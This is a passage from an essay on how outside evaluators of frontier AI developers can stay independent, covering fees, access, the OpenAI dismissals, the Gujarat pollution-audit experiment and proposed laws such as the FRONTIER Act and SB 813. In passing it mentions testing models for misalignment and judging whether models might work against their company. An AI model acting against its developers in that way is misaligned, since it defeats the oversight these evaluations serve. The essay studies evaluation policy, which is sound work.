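Much of this advice is compatible, but the three disagree about withheld evidence. The Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, so it might accept many of those in METR's report on Anthropic. But it wants a time limit on the redaction process, and Apollo's summary of its terms mentions none. The Forum also asks companies to release evidence as well as findings, and Cotra argues for publishing the evidence behind a judgement. Apollo's terms, however, let OpenAI remove that evidence as long as Apollo can explain the effect of removing it.

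They also conflict over conversations with staff. The Forum wants evaluators to speak candidly and directly with relevant employees. An OpenAI employee may be less candid if Apollo might later have to ask the company to attest to what the employee said. Apollo could try to protect the employee by finding the same fact in the company's records, but some problems aren't recorded.

Another tension is between checking claims and looking for problems. Apollo's list makes it easy to see whether Apollo answered the questions it set itself, and a company can't redefine success afterwards. But evaluators checking four claims may miss a danger that isn't on the list. The Forum's broader scope gives evaluators more room to find unexpected problems, but makes it harder to tell whether they have looked hard enough. METR's arrangement at OpenAI falls in between, because METR can follow its own leads inside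 a training run that OpenAI selected.

OpenAI's playbook helps little with the risks Apollo is studying. In a footnote, OpenAI says the playbook does not cover how third parties should test for misalignment, partly because a harness that lets a model work longer may also change how it misbehaves. An evaluator can therefore follow the playbook and still have no agreed way to test Apollo's claims.

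OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance. This can prevent an evaluator from underestimating a model because of a weak harness. But it also gives the company some influence over the method, which the Forum wants to protect from interference. An evaluator can reduce the problem by also running the tests with its own harness and publishing both results.

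## How can an evaluator stay independent of the company it examines?

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish may still go easy on a company it needs something from. It might need the company's money or an invitation to come back. Its staff might hope to work there or have friends who already do.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is easy to follow, but operational dependence is much harder to avoid, because a team that works in Anthropic's offices and on its laptops can't do its job without Anthropic's help.

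### Money

METR, Transluce and Apollo Research are all working at OpenAI, but Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) allow some payments that METR refuses.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Refuses them | Allows them, but had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy | Generally asks for a fair market rate |
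| Gifts | Refuses money from frontier companies and their employees | Accepts and discloses them | Refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | May accept it, and promises to disclose it | Not covered in its published norms |

Apollo wants evaluation to become a normal industry in which evaluators earn fair pay. It takes no fee that depends on the result, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Charging fees also makes an evaluator less dependent on a few large donors.

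Even a fee that doesn't depend on the result can influence it, because the company decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from each of two developers, and a harsh report on one would raise the chance of losing that developer's contract from 10% to 40%. The report would reduce the evaluator's expected income the following year by $600,000, or 15%. If the evaluator had 20 such clients, the same loss would be only 1.5% of its income. A large accounting firm can spread its risk across many clients, but an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients.

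METR avoids this problem by refusing fees. Gyges replies that the tokens METR accepts are the main thing AI companies sell and are worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash doesn't make METR financially independent. Gyges is partly right. Tokens used to test a developer's own model are closer to access than to pay, but METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those. With about $71 million in commitments, it could probably afford to, but it would be buying them from the same companies.

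Gyges also traces some of METR's donations back to people with a stake in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, the largest source of money for nonprofit work on AI, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly stopped taking Coefficient's money, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient paid for. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

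Even if Gyges is right about the RAND grant, it gives Anthropic much less influence than a fee would. To punish METR for a harsh report, Anthropic would have to persuade an investor to persuade a foundation to persuade RAND. The connection is still worth disclosing, since Anthropic's investors could lose money if METR's findings hurt the company.

Transluce discloses its funding in unusual detail. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so a sceptic might worry that it will be too hard on a competitor of Anthropic, rather than too lenient. There is no sign of either bias, but readers who know the figures can watch for both.

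### Continued access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company to give it access. METR acknowledged that this dependence influenced its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

As a result, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. The companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers couldn't tell how much else was missing.

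METR left out weak, unflattering claims that a careful editor might have cut anyway. The danger is that an evaluator might cut weak claims that embarrass a company but keep equally weak ones that flatter it. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to both. It stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices seems to have changed them, but the choices show how an evaluator can soften a report without anyone at the company asking it to.

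A reader replied to METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is less true of METR than of a small, unknown group, which a company could drop without much embarrassment. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, the press would notice, and Amodei has publicly promised to let evaluators in.

An evaluator's independence can also vary between projects at the same company. On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the text, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off on the final version. By contrast, Anthropic had no veto over METR's assessment of the company's research speed, published four days earlier. It would have been a mistake to trust the summary because of the assessment's stronger terms, though METR did state the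 summary's terms at the top.

Gyges considers the friendships of METR's staff the most important objection to its role and the threat of expulsion the least important. METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that the threat of expulsion matters most and the friendships least.

Gyges also blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. METR had earlier been modest about its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older forum post, quotes METR as saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and it has done much deeper work since then.

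### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also discourage its employees from speaking openly to evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The two sides disagree about the reasons. OpenAI said it had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their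 work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not publish details. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him otherwise, giving the way he communicated with METR as the only reason. He said the company told him this verbally and did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

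Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

The letter also describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI still working out its internal policies during it. The three say that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that none of them leaked information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. METR declined to comment on the firings.

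Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that shows its secrets to evaluators needs rules about who may share what, and it may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But even if the firings were justified, they could make other employees more cautious. An employee who has seen OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact, and doesn't know exactly why, may decide it's safer to tell evaluators as little as possible.

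Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak and colleagues also feared that the company would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. It also requires Apollo to involve the company when an unapproved employee contacts Apollo. That rule is at least clear, but it's unlikely to reassure an employee who has information that could embarrass OpenAI.

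The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, but would not protect the employees who talk to them. Even a completely independent evaluator may learn little if employees are afraid to talk to it.

### Jobs, friendships and shared outlook

The dismissed researchers' careers also show how easily people move between evaluators and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the British institute before returning to OpenAI. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently went the other way, leaving to join METR.

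People who move between developers and evaluators spread useful knowledge. Someone who has worked at a developer knows where problems tend to arise, and a former evaluator may argue strongly for safety inside a company. But an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Former employees of a developer can have a different conflict of interest, since they often can't sell their shares right away. Tech Policy Press lists such shares, and later jobs at the companies being assessed, among the threats to assessors' independence.

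Friendships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. Gyges thinks METR's social ties would probably disqualify an accountant, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little relative to METR's budget, and readers would learn more from it than from a general statement that some staff have strong social ties to AI companies.

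One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, which resolves the conflict-of-interest complaint for that investigation. The investigator should step aside from any later work at OpenAI, or METR should disclose the tie.

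AI companies and safety officials also defend these connections by saying that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. That's true, and a rule against all personal ties might exclude most of the qualified people. But the field's small size is also a good reason to train people from outside it, such as accountants, security testers and engineers from other industries.

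Critics of evaluators' ties to effective altruism have named individuals at METR, among others. METR's reply that it takes no money from frontier companies doesn't really address this criticism, which is about what evaluators believe.

A shared outlook could bias an evaluator in either direction. People who joined the field because they feared an AI catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming. They may also trust a company whose leaders share their fears. Gyges worries about leniency, but METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was speeding up more than the company's public report had suggested. Someone who distrusts effective altruism might see that finding as alarmism. Even if METR cut every financial tie to Anthropic, this critic would still need to see the evidence or hear from an evaluator with different views.

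### When the examined company pays

Other industries have much more experience with auditors who depend on the companies they examine. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it also audited. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen overlooked signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

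The AI Evaluator Forum would bar embedded evaluators from doing other significant business with the company they examine. A small nonprofit can meet this condition more easily than a large consulting firm such as Accenture, which offers many services besides evaluation.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar problem when the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies. One compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. The other found that one agency's internal monitoring team had judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated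 them. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency seem to have had a more accurate view of the products than its ratings reflected.

Neither study could rule out every other explanation, because nobody assigned the payment arrangements at random. Duflo and colleagues did randomize payment arrangements in a study of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Their study provides the best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they examine.

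### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The written safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

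It still worked badly. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They left about half under the old rules. For the rest, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter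 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than unusually good results. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the strongest incentive to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

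Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an extra 26,000.

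A simple formula shows how the changes worked together. A purely self-interested auditor will lie if

*B > qL*,

where *B* is what the auditor gains from a false report, *q* is the chance that someone catches it, and *L* is what the auditor then loses. Random assignment and fixed pay reduce *B*, because pleasing a factory no longer brings in more work. Repeat measurements raise *q*. Pay for accuracy raises *L*.

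The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but it didn't come from the random assignment. They also argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. Even with repeat measurements, auditors known for leniency would still win business if factories chose their own auditors.

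### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment's main lesson for AI is that the same people can report differently under different incentives. METR and Apollo may have honest, able staff, but whom they depend on still matters. The old system also shows that weak safeguards can fail. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could stay with a factory and threatened to disqualify those who cheated, but more than a quarter of audits were false.

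But there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, so better incentives would probably improve AI evaluations less than they improved Gujarat's audits. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Repeat measurements also work best when two competent people should get the same answer. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's benchmark tests, repeat its attacks on a safeguard or search the same logs. The team couldn't so easily repeat a judgement about whether a company's models might work against the company. Two careful evaluators could disagree about that, and paying them for agreement would penalise the first one to notice a new danger.

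Random assignment is harder too. The researchers could spread hundreds of factories among around 40 audit firms, whereas six or so frontier developers share a few specialised evaluators. Only two teams might be qualified to examine a particular risk, and one of them might already know the company's systems well.

Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off. The factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more truthful reports and act on them. An AI company that faces no penalty has less reason to respond to an accurate report, unless the publicity hurts it.

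### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No pay from developers | The hope of future fees | Dependence on access, free tokens and donors |
| A pooled fund that chooses and pays evaluators | One company's power to reward or drop its evaluator | The industry's joint power over the fund, and each company's control of access |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Friendships, hopes of a job and control of access |
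| Several evaluators at once | Reliance on one team's judgement and outlook | A company's ability to favour the gentlest team |
| Rotation | Friendships and habits that grow over a long engagement | Any reward for a reputation for leniency |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job soon after an evaluation | Friendships, and jobs after the period ends |
| Disclosure of ties | Readers' ignorance of a conflict | The conflict itself |

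Tech Policy Press gives the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. Five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors. In the earlier example, this arrangement would remove the $600,000 cost of writing a harsh report, because the company could no longer cancel the contract.

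The plan doesn't say what would happen if several companies disliked the findings and cut their contributions together. Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the money for their central pool themselves. An industry fund would be safer if companies committed their money for several years and couldn't withdraw it early. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be confident that they will stay funded after an unflattering report.

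Several evaluators can check one another only if at least two of them examine the same thing. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, but they mostly study different questions, so if one makes a lenient finding, the other three might not notice. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. This mix could bring more varied views, as long as the teams' work overlaps and the company doesn't quietly stop inviting the toughest one.

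Tech Policy Press also recommends rotating evaluators after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. The United States considered mandatory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, and three former heads of its financial regulator supported it, but Congress left it out of the reform it passed. In Gujarat, rotation did little by itself because each new client still chose and paid its auditor. Rotating frontier AI evaluators would also lose knowledge built up over time, such as what METR has learned about Anthropic from a year of reviews. Replacing some of the people on a team every year or two would keep more of that knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

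A cooling-off period would bar evaluation staff from working for a company for, say, a year after they examined it. This would make recruiting harder, since many good candidates might not want to give up the chance of such a job, and hiring is already METR's main constraint. So it would make sense to apply the rule only to the people who lead an evaluation or sign its conclusions. People who come from a developer could instead sell their shares in it or stay out of evaluations of it, as Apollo's rules already require of anyone with a financial interest.

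Evaluators can start disclosing their conflicts of interest immediately and with little effort. METR has promised that its assessments of companies will disclose any conflicts it can't remove. But readers who know that 32% of an evaluator's revenue came from one company's employees still can't work out how much to discount the evaluator's findings. Disclosure helps most when it leads to a further step, such as asking a second evaluator to check the work.

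Evaluators would also have more to lose from a misleading report if they belonged to a profession that could punish them for it. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of qualified assurers, procedures for complaints and whistleblowers, and published disciplinary decisions. In serious cases, the profession could remove someone from the register. Such penalties would raise *L* in the formula above. But Gujarat's auditors already risked being struck off, and that threat had little effect when nobody was checking their work.

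None of these remedies stops a company from ending an evaluator's access. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have given an auditor enforceable oversight powers by contract. For example, a company could agree to a fixed term of two or three years and promise to publish its reasons and the evaluator's reply if it ended the term early. The company could still break such a contract, but it couldn't keep the breach secret.

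## Should the law require outside evaluation?

At present, an AI company can refuse an evaluator, choose what it may study and end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. OpenAI, for instance, decided which weeks of the Hugging Face incident the outside investigators could examine. If the law required outside evaluation, companies would have to give evaluators the records they needed. Competitors would face the same scrutiny, so a careful company would no longer put itself at a disadvantage by accepting it.

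Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, who chooses and pays the evaluator, and what happens after a bad report. The table compares the main designs, some of which are voluntary.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Congress and the Commerce Department | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | A required response and publication, or an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
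| Connecticut's pilot | The state | The developer, from up to five approved organisations | The developer | No certificate to use in court |
| California's SB 813 | The state sets criteria for evaluators, not for models | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | Nothing automatic |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | A higher premium or no cover |
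| Government testing | The government | The government | Mostly taxpayers | Negotiation, or an order under other laws |
| Industry body | The companies, perhaps with government guidance | The body | Probably the companies | Depends on the body's powers |
| White House pressure | The White House | The White House or the developer | Unsettled | A call to the company |
| EU rules | EU law and a code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | Enforcement by the EU AI Office |

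### Licensed private verifiers

Most American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers against set safety outcomes. The government decides how safe a model has to be, and the IVOs compete to work out how to test it.

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a voluntary version proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which developers that met a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, turned Ball's version into a model bill.

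Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with AI better than legislators can. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. Hadfield says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the necessary tests don't exist yet. She expects a market of paid verifiers to attract the investment and talent to invent them, so she wouldn't simply give the government's own testers more money.

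In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required IVO checks for the most powerful models. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats objected within hours.

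Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with two more sponsors from each party. According to BillTrack50, it would still override state laws that impose new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, but would leave states free to protect consumers and children.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

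The IVO requirement would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework and practices were good enough to control catastrophic risks, including risks from models the developer used only internally. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

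The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could impose security rules, but the IVO would report any serious limits on its access. Assessments would then follow a fixed timetable:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
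3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the IVO's opinion to the Commerce Department.

The public would benefit less than the government, because companies could still redact trade secrets. The public might learn no more than it did from METR's November report on Anthropic. The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could read everything, which would be a large improvement for the government, and the department could review a redaction that looked too broad.

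If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power would be a major change, because no published finding by a third-party evaluator has yet stopped a release.

The consequences of an ordinary bad report are weaker. The bill's fines for this part of the process, up to $1 million a day for each violation, are mainly for breaches of procedure such as denying access. A developer wouldn't automatically be fined because an IVO thought its safeguards were poor, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when a developer must correct a problem. A court order to comply would probably matter more than the fines, since a year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, less than 1% of revenue for a company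 with $50 billion in annual revenue.

The bill's standard is also odd. It treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so on a simple comparison the model would pass, though few people would call it safe. An IVO with good security testers might also have no particular skill in estimating a model's economic benefits.

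A strict official might also license no IVOs. Before licensing one, the department would have to find that every part of the IVO's plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the standard. Yet the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, and Hadfield writes that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. If no IVO were licensed, developers would have no duty to hire one, because that duty begins a year after the department first licenses an IVO with room for a client.

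Even without such a delay, the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it took all 180 days and licensed an IVO the next day, developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law.

The bill hasn't got far. The last action on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page is the House's referral to two committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed it.

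That is a stronger position than OpenAI took in the spring. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals from around that time. The Great American AI Act would have let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted the government itself to be able to block or deter a release after a bad outside assessment. OpenAI would have given the government only an advisory role and let developers choose their auditors, with no licensing system.

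### Connecticut, Virginia and California

Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026. In May, Connecticut approved a voluntary pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. A developer with an IVO's certificate would have an easier time defending itself in court but could still be sued.

California went further on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the state's IVO bill, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, describes the bill as having failed. The confusion is understandable because the law that passed is much weaker than the bill in the essay, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards.

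The final law has no such shield and doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. If a company has had an audit under a recognised standard, a court may treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the company's AI caused harm. California has no IVOs yet, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the state's Government Operations Agency then has another year to write the criteria for approving them.

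The case for a voluntary scheme is that evaluators and regulators can learn how to do evaluations before anyone's right to release a model depends on them. The objection is that the companies with the most to hide won't sign up. Giving participants an advantage in court could persuade some of these companies to join, but a large advantage might also protect companies that had passed a shallow audit.

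The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, argued that the court provision could push companies into audits they didn't need, just to defend themselves. It also thought California should wait for international standards. OpenAI is a member of the Alliance but supported SB 813.

### Would insurers choose better evaluators?

Under most IVO proposals, the developer would choose and pay the organisation that examines it. AI Frontiers considers this the model's key flaw, and the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest the worry is reasonable. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department revoke an IVO's licence for missing serious problems, but it would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a lenient IVO would rarely have to pay for the damage.

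AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it would have reason to hire strict evaluators. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that was lenient too often would go out of business.

Insurers can also have reasons to protect people other than the policyholder. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does, because it would have to pay for the other houses if a fire spread.

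For AI, this works best when the insurer must cover the full cost of an accident. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by three percentage points. An insurer covering the full loss would save an average of $30 million a year in claims, so it would probably insist on the safeguard.

Suppose instead that the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The safeguard would be worth $50 million a year to society, but an insurer whose cover stopped at $5 billion would save only $500,000 a year and wouldn't demand it. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI disasters itself and charge developers according to their risk. But Trout accepts that the financial argument fails for risks to human survival, because no government could pay for those either.

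Insurance also depends on liability. LawAI points out in a separate comment on state policy that premiums would stop reflecting the danger if developers weren't legally responsible for the harm they caused. If a legislature required insurance but shielded developers from lawsuits, insurers would lose much of their reason to check the developers.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) have a good reply in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*: insurers need outside verification first. Freedman runs Fathom, so this is partly advocacy, but insurers' caution supports the point. AIG and other insurers have sought permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

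Cyber insurance shows how slow the process can be. LawAI explains that companies often hid attacks to protect their reputations, so insurers didn't know how common or costly the attacks were. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to check their customers' security.

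The two proposals would work better together. A law could require developers to have both insurance and a licensed IVO, and let the insurer choose the IVO. The developer would still pay, but it could no longer reward an evaluator for being lenient. For disasters too large to insure, the government would have to choose the evaluator itself or use a pooled fund, which Anthropic has also suggested.

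### Testing by the government itself

The best argument for state testing is that a government can use classified information to test a model and can act on the result without waiting for a company's permission to publish. This argument is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks. State testing also avoids paying private evaluators to do a public job. But if the government keeps its methods secret, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the model well.

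The White House has a formally voluntary framework for testing frontier models. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House wouldn't publish the latest version. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objects that nobody outside the process would know which companies it covered, who the evaluators were or what a model had to do to pass. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, but supporters of regulation could make the same objection.

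Secrecy makes it hard for the public to detect when an official has approved a dangerous model because its developer has political friends, or blocked a safe one because its developer has enemies. Either decision might look the same as an honest one. The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 raised this problem, since the company said the government had shown it very little evidence.

The government has a legitimate reason to hide details that would help an attacker. Londoño accepts this but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. That seems right, since the government could publish its rules and a short verdict for each model while keeping the test questions secret.

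### An industry body, or a call from the White House

In a self-regulatory organisation, companies agree on minimum standards and pay for a body that enforces them. American stockbrokers have one called FINRA, and some officials have discussed an AI version. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks such a body could choose suitable evaluators and set rules for incident investigations. It could start before Congress passed a law, and its staff would understand the industry.

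Freedman and Hadfield want the verifiers outside the industry's control. An industry body has a reason to set standards that all its members can meet. Leicht reports that many observers expect it to have little power to enforce its rules, and that companies less worried about safety might weaken the standards. A law could reduce these problems by letting a regulator reject weak rules, as the US securities regulator can with FINRA's.

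Leicht's own proposal is quicker and less orderly. White House officials would tell developers that they want evaluators inside the companies. After an incident, an official would phone the company's chief executive and ask for an outside investigation. The evaluators couldn't give orders, but they could call someone in government with the power to intervene. Leicht expects developers to comply because none of them wants to risk the consequences of refusing.

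The proposal's main advantage is speed. Writing in September, before the midterm elections, Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord on outside audits, so pressure can produce promises quickly. Official backing might also help evaluators recruit people who would otherwise join a developer's safety team.

The proposal also gives the White House a lot of power without clear legal limits. Leicht admits that the arrangement is objectionable and may not be fully constitutional, but thinks it is better than leaving a few companies in control. A company that received an unreasonable demand might have nowhere to appeal, and an official could just as easily decide to make no demand. The administration could make the arrangement more stable through contracts and written agreements with evaluators, which Leicht suggests as steps towards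 a law.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has the most developed rules on access for evaluators, although they leave many details unspecified. Its AI Act requires companies to assess their most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

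The code doesn't explain in practical terms what "appropriate" means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests three levels of access. For a small update, evaluators might only send questions to the model and read its answers. For a large jump in capability, they'd also see some of its internal activity and substantial information about how the developer built it. For the biggest changes, they could examine all its internal workings and retrain it.

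A flexible word lets the rules adapt as testing improves, while a fixed list of required access could soon be out of date. But a company can use the vagueness to offer evaluators very little. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator could keep the flexibility by publishing examples of what it would accept and updating them each year.

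### Who checks the evaluators?

If the law requires outside evaluation, some unqualified people will start offering it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into box-ticking unless someone maintains high standards, and they want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. One solution is an "auditor of auditors", a body that inspects evaluators and can stop bad ones from working. The United States created such a body for the accountants who audit listed companies after the Enron scandal.

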